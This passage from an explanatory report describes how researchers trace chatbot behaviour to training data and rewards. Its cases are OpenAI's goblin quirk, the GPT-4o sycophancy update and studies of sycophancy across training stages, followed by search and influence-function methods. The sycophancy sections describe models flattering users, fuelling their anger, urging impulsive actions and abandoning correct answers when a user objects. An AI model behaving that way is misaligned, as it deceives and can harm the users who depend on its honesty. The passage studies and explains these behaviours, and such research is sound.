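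OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking used those words less once the personality was gone. This drop is the closest the account comes to causal evidence, but it is evidence about the prompt, because retiring a personality does not retrain the model. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore told it in Codex's instructions never to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, which suppresses the words but does not remove the habit from the weights. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people noticed this odd instruction before OpenAI explained it.

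OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if a later model no longer mentions goblins, nobody will know which change was responsible. Four training runs from the same checkpoint could separate the two effects by covering each combination of keeping or removing the reward and keeping or removing the creature examples. The runs could use a small model, with each repeated a few times to allow for chance. They would still not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins.

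### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious pattern. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced that the company had withdrawn the update and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. The company published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

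According to the fuller account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery loses 0.7 points overall, so training discourages it. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4 and the scores stay the same, flattery gains 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

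The evidence on causes is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April. This was an intervention, so if the flattery stopped, the update had caused it. But the rollback does not show which part of the update was responsible, and OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". If the flattery came from the combination of changes, testing them one at a time would have missed it. Only retraining with different combinations could show whether the combination was responsible, and OpenAI's account includes no such runs.

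OpenAI's checks before the launch had a related weakness. The standard evaluations looked good but did not track sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. The user trial could not catch a fault that came from user ratings, because users who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in both.

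Unlike the goblins, the flattery appeared everywhere at once, after a single update. OpenAI's account does not mention reused outputs, so reward alone may have amplified it.

### Is preference training to blame?

The GPT-4o episode fits a common view that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human preferences, because people reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a theory of this process, but notes that the earlier evidence is mostly observational and often does not show whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

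Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training, which is usually blamed for sycophancy, plays a secondary role. They tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training and measured the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
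|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates or protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
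| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues stress that after supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of their later score. That percentage understates how much preference training sometimes mattered. When Tülu 3 judged opinions, fine-tuning added 12.7 points and preference training another 7.2, more than a third of the total rise. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers and uses no human preferences.

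To look for sources in the data, Yang and colleagues searched each model's activations for a sycophancy direction:

1. They took 450 questions in which a person states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two answers. They gave the model each question with the agreeing answer and with the disagreeing one, and averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter. This average is the direction v.
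2. They added v to the activations, or subtracted it, to check that it affected behaviour. On 20 open-ended questions, adding it raised the sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3 it rose only from 27 to 28, although subtracting v lowered it to 16.
3. They ran samples from each training dataset through the model and scored each text x by its average activation a(x), compared with the average μ over all the sampled data: s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v / ‖v‖.

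Yang and colleagues took the direction mainly from each final model, and directions from the base models led to the same conclusions. Fine-tuning data and preference data had similar average scores, except that preference data scored higher for OLMo 3 and lower for Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning sets. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern mainly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

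The benchmark results support this better than the dataset scores do. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a high score does not show that a dataset caused anything. The top datasets contain many personas and words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness. Preference training also depends on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, which an average over the dataset hides. Yang and colleagues found that chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families.

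Reused outputs also make it harder to tell where the flattery began. Much of the fine-tuning data comes from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. If those models learned to flatter from human ratings and then wrote flattering examples, the pattern would still originate in preferences, but in those used to train the earlier models. Yang and colleagues cannot rule this out. They scored one set of human preference data, and it scored lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data, but it was not the data used to train those frontier models.

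### What retraining shows

The strongest evidence that preference training can amplify a pattern comes from experiments that changed the training itself. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B dropped a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after direct preference optimisation.

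In half of the preference data, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the labels caused the difference. The researchers also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the results. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the chosen answers produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that preference training did.

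Whether preference training has this effect depends heavily on which models wrote the answers. Tülu 3's original preference data, with answers from many models, slightly lowered its rate. With new answers from the same large and tiny models, the rate more than doubled. Here too, a trait passed from one model to another through reused outputs.

Part of the dispute comes from measuring different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how far a user's claim moves the model toward the suggested answer (the push) from how strongly the model favored its own answer beforehand (the lead). If the model gives its own answer probability p(a) and the user's suggestion p(x), its lead is log p(a) − log p(x), and it can switch to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that starts at 90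 against 5 percent has a lead of 2.9, and one at 60 against 30 percent has a lead of 0.7. A push of 2 overturns only the second model's answer, even though the user's claim had the same influence on both. Using this measure on 13 checkpoints, Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping an earlier answer just because the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained model.

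Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, partly disagree. They studied 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, mostly using moral questions for which they had supplied the model's first answer. In most lines, they found both kinds of yielding before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose sharply when instructions entered the data late in pretraining. But the questions on which a released model yields depended mostly on its own post-training. When predicting these questions for Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while using a sibling model from the same base removed 19 percent. Investigators may therefore need to examine one training stage to explain why a chatbot gave in on a particular question and another to explain why it gives in so often.

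### Why a search for source documents is not enough

A search of the pretraining text for goblins would presumably turn up fairy tales and game manuals. These explain how the model knows the word, but not why its use rose by 175 percent after one launch. A search of the fine-tuning data would turn up closer matches, some of which might be outputs of an earlier model. Deleting those outputs could help, because they pass the habit on to the next model, but they would also be a result of the reward. To identify such outputs, the investigator needs to know who or what wrote each example, and when.

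Training rewards may leave no document to find. Yang and colleagues could not score the reinforcement learning stages because developers release only the prompts and rewards for them, not the rewarded answers that the model wrote during training.

In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, even the full text of the training data was not enough to explain the model's sycophancy. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to the user. Chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9 versus 6.4 percent). Removing the 60,000 pairs that an activation-based attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy. The runs that ended at 35 and 0.6 percent used exactly the same documents and differed only in which answer of each pair was labeled "chosen", so no search of the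 text could have explained the difference between them.

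## Finding training documents that match an output

A text search can show whether a sentence in a chatbot's reply also occurs in its training data, though it cannot find a reward used in training. The size of the data makes searching difficult. The training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. A program that read a billion tokens per second would need 77 minutes to search it for one phrase. Sorting the text in advance cuts the search time to a fraction of a second.

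### How a suffix array works

A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose that the whole training set is "I am awake and I am software", which has seven words and therefore seven suffixes:

| Place in the list | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | am awake and I am software |
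| 2 | 6 | am software |
| 3 | 4 | and I am software |
| 4 | 3 | awake and I am software |
| 5 | 1 | I am awake and I am software |
| 6 | 5 | I am software |
| 7 | 7 | software |

The suffix array is the middle column: 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5, 7. The computer doesn't store the suffixes themselves, because it can read any of them from the original text. Every occurrence of a phrase is the start of some suffix, so in the sorted list all the occurrences are next to each other. The suffixes that start with "I am" are in places 5 and 6 of the list, so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 1 and 5 in the text.

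To find those places, the computer looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats this with the other half. Doubling the length of the text adds one step, so searching a list of 4.6 trillion suffixes takes about 42 steps.

The same lookup finds partial matches. "I am alive" does not occur in the text, but it would sort between places 4 and 5. Since sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning together, one of these two neighbours must begin with the longest match. The suffix in place 4 starts differently, and the one in place 5 starts with "I am", so the longest match is two words.

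Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to trillions of tokens in *Infini-gram*. Their search engine, infini-gram, needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. One computer indexed a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and the engine can count a phrase of any length in that corpus in less than 20 milliseconds on average. A table of every five-token sequence in the same corpus would take 28 terabytes, almost three times as much as the index, and wouldn't give counts for longer phrases.

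### From a reply to a list of documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) presents a tool built on infini-gram that takes a whole reply and shows where parts of it occur in the model's training data.

1. Starting from each token of the reply, the tool looks up the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones. A run may not continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
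2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens in the reply.
3. For each of these runs, it retrieves up to ten documents. If more than ten contain the run, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping runs into one highlighted passage, and excerpts from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the user's prompt and the reply, and marks their relevance as high, medium or low.

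The tool measures how distinctive a run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Five tokens that each make up one in a hundred tokens of the data give 10⁻¹⁰, while three that each make up one in a million give 10⁻¹⁸, so the tool ranks the shorter run as more distinctive. When Liu and colleagues ranked runs by length instead, the share of the top five documents that were relevant fell from 53 to 49 percent.

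These steps keep the display readable but can mislead an investigator. A sentence without a highlight may still occur in the training data, because the tool discards most matches in the second step. As Ai2's *Going beyond open data* points out, a highlighted passage may not occur in full in any document, because the tool may have joined it from overlapping pieces. If a particular sentence matters, searching the index for it directly is safer.

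For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, including 1.7 million from post-training. The post-training documents contain only 0.03 percent of the tokens, but omitting them would leave a serious gap, since Šekrst found the stock denials of consciousness mainly in fine-tuning data. In a test on 98 conversations, with replies averaging 458 tokens, the tool took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and retrieve the documents. It spends most of that time reading from disk, with about 960 reads for each token of the reply.

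When Ai2 launched the tool in April 2025, it covered OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and a smaller model called OLMoE. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced a new family of models that November and promised that users could trace the models' outputs to the training data. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried the tool on the family's 32B Think model, which has a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 in December, so the tool's coverage may have changed. The Playground, Ai2's public chat site, shows which models it currently covers. The method would work for any model, but only someone with the full training data can build the index.

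### How to read a match

Many of the documents that the tool displays have little to do with the reply. An expert rated the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). With an early version of the tool, the first document scored 1.90 on average and the top five scored 1.43. After finding that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.73, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to improve the tool's settings. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 1.73 to 1.82 for the first document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five. Even then, only 63 percent of the first documents scored at least 2. They tuned the settings on the same 98 conversations, so the tool might do slightly worse on new ones.

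Willison ran into this problem when he asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model falsely claimed that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. The tool matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" in documents unrelated to him, but it did not trace either claim.

A match with post-training data can be more useful. OLMo 2 13B's responses gave a knowledge cutoff of August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. The tool found the August date in post-training examples, and Ai2 removed such dates from the post-training data of the 32B model. The examples are a plausible source of the false claim because they contain the same specific error. The evidence would be stronger if Ai2 had retrained the 13B model without them and reported whether the claim disappeared.

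A word-for-word match is weaker evidence of copying when the matching text is a correct calculation. When an OLMo model solved a competition problem, the tool found one line of its working word for word in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. A model that had learned the general formula could well write the same line, though Ai2 comments that the model could easily have memorised it.

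The location of matches within a reply also needs a baseline. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in its decision. These percentages don't alone show that the model copies phrases but not moral judgments, because a decision takes far fewer words than the reasoning behind it and would contain few of the matching tokens even if the model copied at the same rate throughout.

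Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. They chose exact matching partly because they assumed that documents with the same wording as the output are likely to have influenced the model. This assumption is a reasonable basis for choosing which documents to examine first, but their experiments measured only relevance and did not test it.

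### Searching by shared words

Exact matching works poorly when someone changes a few words. In code, for example, programmers can rename variables without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with another method, HST, on code with renamed variables. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 when the true source is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 0.30 to 0.45 lower than HST, because each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many programs share.

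BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ignores word order and scores each document by the words it shares with the query. A common version is:

score(d) = Σ idf(w) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · ℓ))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, f is how often w occurs in document d, ℓ is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are settings. The factor idf(w) gives rare words more weight. If n of N documents contain w, idf(w) is log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in 10 of them gets a weight of 4.6, and one that occurs in 990 gets 0.01. Each further occurrence of a word in a document adds less to the score. With k = 1.5, ten occurrences in a document of average length count 2.2 times as much as one.

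For the query "Gravity is memory seen from outside", BM25 would find a page containing "Seen from the outside, gravity is only memory", even though the longest exact match is two words. It would also give a high score to "Memory is gravity seen from outside", which makes a different claim. A page that called gravity "a record of the past" would score low because it shares few words with the query.

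OLMoTrace uses BM25 only in its last step, to rank documents that exact matching has already found. It therefore cannot find a document that shares many individual words with the reply but no distinctive phrase. To find such documents, an investigator has to run BM25 on the whole corpus.

### Searching by meaning

Embedding retrieval can find sources that share hardly any words with the output, such as paraphrases and, if the embedding model handles several languages, translations. A program splits the corpus into passages and computes an embedding for each in advance. It then embeds the output and returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity.

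Embeddings handle negation poorly, so a search for "Gravity is memory" may also return "Gravity is not memory". A search may also miss a relevant sentence in a long passage, because one sentence may hardly affect the passage's embedding. Embedding retrieval always returns the nearest passage, even if the corpus contains no source, whereas exact matching can return nothing. Investigators therefore need to know how similar the nearest passage usually is when there is no source. They can estimate this by searching for statements about people and places they have just invented.

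### Why a test needs decoys

To measure how well such methods find a source, researchers need outputs whose source they already know. *DataDignity* creates such outputs with FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about made-up people, places and things.

1. Three language models wrote the articles. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any article whose title seemed to refer to something real.
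2. For each article they made paraphrases, new texts built around the same facts, and decoys. A decoy keeps the topic, the names, the style and much of the wording, but lacks the facts that answer the test questions or gets them wrong.
3. They continued the training of nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on this text.
4. They asked each model five questions per article, which had not been in the training text, and collected the answers.
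5. Each search method then ranked the documents by how likely they were to be the source of an answer. The score, Recall@10, is the percentage of answers for which the top ten contained the original article or a version with the same facts.

Suppose one article describes an invented lighthouse designed by Ilse Brandt, and its decoy describes the same lighthouse but names a different designer. The model answers that Ilse Brandt designed it. Without the decoy, a search method could score perfectly just by finding the one article about that lighthouse. The decoy matches the topic equally well, so only a method that responds to the designer's name can reliably rank the true source higher. An investigator faces the same problem with real data, where many pages cover a topic but only a few contain the claim in question.

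The researchers compared eleven existing methods with two new ones. Two of the existing methods used MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two texts share as a proportion of all the sequences in either. The others used embeddings, and none used BM25. The first new method, SteerFuse, combines embedding similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's activations while it reads each document. The second, ScoringModel, is a small neural network trained on answers with known sources. For each answer r with source D⁺, training minimises:

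L = −log( exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D)) )

Here s is the network's score for an answer-document pair, and the sum runs over wrong documents, including decoys. If the source and a single decoy both score 2, the loss is 0.69. If the decoy's score falls to 0, the loss falls to 0.13. So training rewards the network for scoring the source higher than a document that closely resembles it.

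| Type of question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Content words replaced by unrelated ones, with a key | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel raised average Recall@10 from 37.3 to 52.2, but it was trained on 80 percent of the articles and their decoys before being tested on the rest, while most of the existing methods had no such training. To use it on a real corpus, an investigator would first have to create similar training examples. Even the best method missed the source of about four in five answers to indirect questions.

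MinHash found almost nothing, probably because the answers were so short. Its scores were at most 0.5 for every model. If an answer contains five word sequences and all of them occur in an article with 500, the two texts still share only 1 percent of their combined sequences. A search for the exact phrase would not have this problem.

The choice of query also made a large difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding method scored 3.7 on plain questions when it searched for the answer alone and 28.9 when it searched for the question and answer together. A short answer such as "in 1887" hardly identifies an article. But when unrelated words had replaced much of the question, including the question in the search lowered the score from 35.7 to 9.5.

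The comparison may exaggerate how much SteerFuse improves on existing methods. According to the study, embedding similarity accounts for about 96 percent of what SteerFuse gains by combining its two signals. Yet on plain questions to Qwen3 8B, SteerFuse scored 76.4, while the same embedding model scored only 39.7 when tested on its own as an existing method. The embeddings may have been set up better inside SteerFuse than in the separate test.

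Recall@10 is also a lenient test of whether a method can tell a source from its decoy, since both can appear in the top ten. Recall@1 would require the source to come first. The models apparently trained on the decoys too, so a model might have learned a wrong fact from a decoy, and the benchmark would still count the original article as the source. In FakeWiki, "known provenance" therefore means that the researchers know which documents contain the right answer. *DataDignity* cautions that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the output.

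### Retrieval built into a model

Steerling-8B, a model that the company Guide Labs designed to be easier to interpret, has a built-in embedding search of this kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model traces a reply to training data.

1. In advance, a separate embedding model turns about 11 billion passages of training text into lists of 1,024 numbers. Compression shrinks each list from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the finished index takes up 808 gigabytes.
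2. The software splits a reply into passages and averages Steerling's internal representation of each.
3. Steerling and the embedding model represent text differently, so a small neural network translates the average into an embedding that the index can use.
4. The software returns the training passages with the most similar embeddings.

The search retrieves texts by their similarity to a query taken from Steerling's own activations, but it does not derive its scores from the model's computation. Madsen and colleagues state that it does not show which texts the model drew on, and they describe it as a proxy for influence rather than a causal account. The results may still be a useful reading list, but they need the same checks as those of any other embedding search.

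Madsen and colleagues tested the index with 1,000 passages taken from it, and the ten nearest results included the passage itself 96.8 percent of the time. So compression does little harm to the search. But the test did not involve the translation in the third step or measure how often the search finds the source of a reply, which would require something like FakeWiki.

### Three sentences from one reply

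Suppose the chatbot in the awakening example is an open model, and an investigator can search all its training data. The counts below are invented.

| Sentence in the reply | Exact matches | Nearest passages by embedding |
|---|---|---|
| "This changes the way we think about the universe." | 12,400 | Popular science articles on many subjects |
| "Gravity is memory seen from outside." | 1, in a forum post | The same post, then essays about gravity |
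| "Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds further each century than Newton's theory predicts." | 0 | Hundreds of textbook passages with the same fact |

The first sentence has 12,400 matches, so it is a stock phrase. The investigator has no reason to single out any one document, and deleting one would probably make no measurable difference. Where the matches occur could still be informative. If post-training data makes up 0.03 percent of the tokens, it should contain about four of the matches by chance. If it contained 2,000, the investigator would have good reason to check post-training first.

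If the index is accurate, the single match for the gravity sentence shows that the developer trained the model on the forum post, but not that the model took the sentence from it. Random words would almost never produce this sentence, but a chatbot that has discussed gravity and memory for 200 turns is more likely to produce it by coincidence. The investigator should first search the log, because the user may have typed the sentence at turn 90. If it isn't there, the investigator should compare the rest of the reply with the post. If the next two sentences also match, coincidence becomes much less likely. The investigator should also search for near-copies, since a version with one extra comma would not count as an exact match but could have taught the model the same sentence. Determining whether the chatbot would have written the sentence without the post requires retraining the model or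 estimating the post's influence.

The lack of an exact match for the sentence about Mercury shows only that the training data does not contain this wording. The model could still have learned the figure from any number of the hundreds of passages that the embedding search finds stating it, so looking for a single source would be pointless. If only one passage contained the figure, that passage would be a strong candidate even if it shared no words with the output. If the search found none, the investigator still could not conclude that the model had derived or invented the figure, because the search might have missed a table, a translation or a page that writes it as 43″.

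## Estimating which training examples caused an output

The most direct way to find out whether the forum post about gravity caused the chatbot's sentence is to retrain the model without it. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, tests only one document at a time, so scoring all 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2 32B's training data would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from the one model that the developer trained.

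### Deriving the influence function

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces influence functions to robust statistics in the 1970s and credits Koh and Liang with bringing them to deep learning in 2017. Computing them requires the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. The Hessian, H, is a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes, so it describes how sharply the loss curves. For a model with a single weight, the Hessian is one number, which is large if the loss forms a narrow valley and small if the valley is wide.

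Let L(z) be the model's loss on a training example z, L(q) its loss on the output under investigation, ∇ the gradient, and n the number of training examples. The derivation, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out in full, goes like this:

1. Assume that training found the weights with the lowest possible average loss. At that point the average gradient is zero, because the pulls of the different examples cancel out.
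2. Give z a little extra weight ε in the training objective. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1/n the example is gone.
3. The extra weight adds a pull of ε∇L(z), so the best weights shift by a small amount Δθ until the pulls cancel again. A shift of Δθ changes the average gradient by HΔθ, so HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, and Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Set ε = −1/n to estimate the shift when z disappears: Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).
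5. Multiply by the gradient of the output's loss to get the effect on the output:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that z supported the output, since removing z would raise the loss on the output and make it less likely. Some papers, including *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), reverse the sign, so the sign convention is worth checking before reading a ranking. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so researchers usually drop it when they only want a ranking.

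Step 3 is exact only for a tiny ε. Step 4 extends it in a straight line to the removal of a whole example.

### An average of three numbers

A model with one weight, θ, shows how inaccurate that straight-line approximation can be. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on each example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data, 4. There, the gradient for the example 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing 9 will change θ by ⅓ · (−5), or about −1.67, which gives 2.33. Refitting the model to 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

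The formula gave the right direction for the change, but its estimate was too small because it used the curvature of all three examples. Removing the 9 also removes a third of the curvature. Dividing −1.67 by the remaining ⅔ gives −2.5, which is the true change. With a million examples, this particular error would shrink to about one part in a million.

Duplicates cause a worse problem, and it doesn't go away with more data.

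| Training data | Fit | After removing one 9 | After removing every 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 9, 9 | 5.25 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 and a thousand 9s | 8.98503 | 8.98501 | 1.5 |

With a second 9 in the data, removing one of them changes the fit by only 1.25, half as much as before. Removing both changes it by 3.75, more than the two separate effects combined (2.5). In the last row, removing one 9 changes the fit by about 0.000015. A thousand such effects add up to 0.015, but removing all the 9s at once changes the fit by 7.485.

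These results come from actual refitting, so even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out would have the same limitation. Adding up the scores of a thousand pages that contain the gravity sentence would therefore not reveal their combined effect. To measure it, an investigator has to find the near-copies and remove them together.

### What the practical methods keep and drop

Nobody can compute the full formula for a language model. The smaller of the two models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained has 124.8 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries and take up 62 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would be even harder, since the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. The gradients are also a problem, because each training example has its own, with one entry for every weight in the model.

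Most current methods shorten the gradients by random projection, which multiplies them by random matrices of +1s and −1s. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues kept 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix. A program can compute the shortened gradient for each training example once, store it, and reuse it for every output.

The methods differ mainly in how they treat curvature, and a model with two weights shows why it matters. Suppose the first weight handles common grammar. Nearly all the training text depends on it, and its curvature is 100. Few texts depend on the second weight, whose curvature is 1. The gravity sentence has the gradient (10, 1), an unrelated news report (10, 0) and the forum post (0, 3). If we ignore curvature and multiply the gradients, the report scores 100 and the post scores 3. Dividing by the curvature lowers the report's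 score to 1 and leaves the post's at 3. Removing the report would change little, because the rest of the training text would keep the grammar weight close to its current value.

**Gradient similarity** scores a training example by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the output's, ignoring curvature. It is based on TracIn, which adds up the dot products of the two gradients over several checkpoints, but the simple version uses only the finished model.

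**TRAK**, from 2023, approximates the trained network's output as a linear function of its weights. It estimates curvature from gradients compressed to fewer dimensions, and it can average scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness in any one model's training.

**TrackStar** estimates curvature from the shortened gradients of both the training examples and the outputs under study. It uses the outputs' gradients to give less weight to directions that many of those outputs share. For example, if an investigator traces a hundred outputs in the same question-and-answer format, that format should not determine how the training examples rank.

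**K-FAC** approximates the Hessian more closely. It assumes that layers do not interact, and approximates each layer's block by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the error signals coming back. For a 1,024 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full block has 17.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices together have 17.8 million. **EK-FAC** adds a correction that takes one more pass over the data.

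**Unrolling methods** calculate how changing an example's weight at one training step would affect all the later steps. They account for the order of the data and the behaviour of the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights), and they don't require training to have reached a minimum. MAGIC does this calculation almost exactly for one run, while SOURCE approximates it with less computation. MAGIC has to work back through training for each output, so it is better suited to a few important outputs than to hundreds.

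In 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters, and Ruis and colleagues later used it on models of 7 and 35 billion. Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and its training corpus of about 160 billion tokens. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) computed gradient similarity for models of 8 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning and for 1,000 documents per model.

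| Method | Curvature | Other main simplification | Main cost | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | Uses only the finished model | One gradient per example | 8 billion, fine-tuned |
| TRAK | From shortened gradients | Treats the network as linear | One gradient per example for each model it averages over | About 300 million, fine-tuned |
| TrackStar | From shortened gradients, adjusted for the outputs | Uses only the finished model | As above for one model, plus a pass to fit the curvature | 8 billion |
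| EK-FAC | Two small tables per layer, corrected | Ignores interaction between layers | Two passes to fit the curvature, then a gradient per example | 52 billion |
| MAGIC | Implicit in the training steps | Extends a tiny change to a whole example | Reworking the training run for each output | 2 billion, fine-tuned |

An investigator can avoid repeating these computations only if they can store the gradients. When Grosse and colleagues used full gradients, they scored outputs in batches, and each new batch required another pass over the training examples. Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the training data, which takes much less computation but can miss the document that influenced the output.

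### Training on the output instead

The influence formula gives the same number if z and q swap places. So instead of asking how a training example affects the output, an investigator can ask how training on the output would affect each example. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions:

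1. Start from the finished model and take ten small training steps that make the output more likely. From the same starting point, take ten that make it less likely.
2. Scale these steps so that weights important to the training data in general move less.
3. Compute the loss of every training passage under both altered models.
4. Rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

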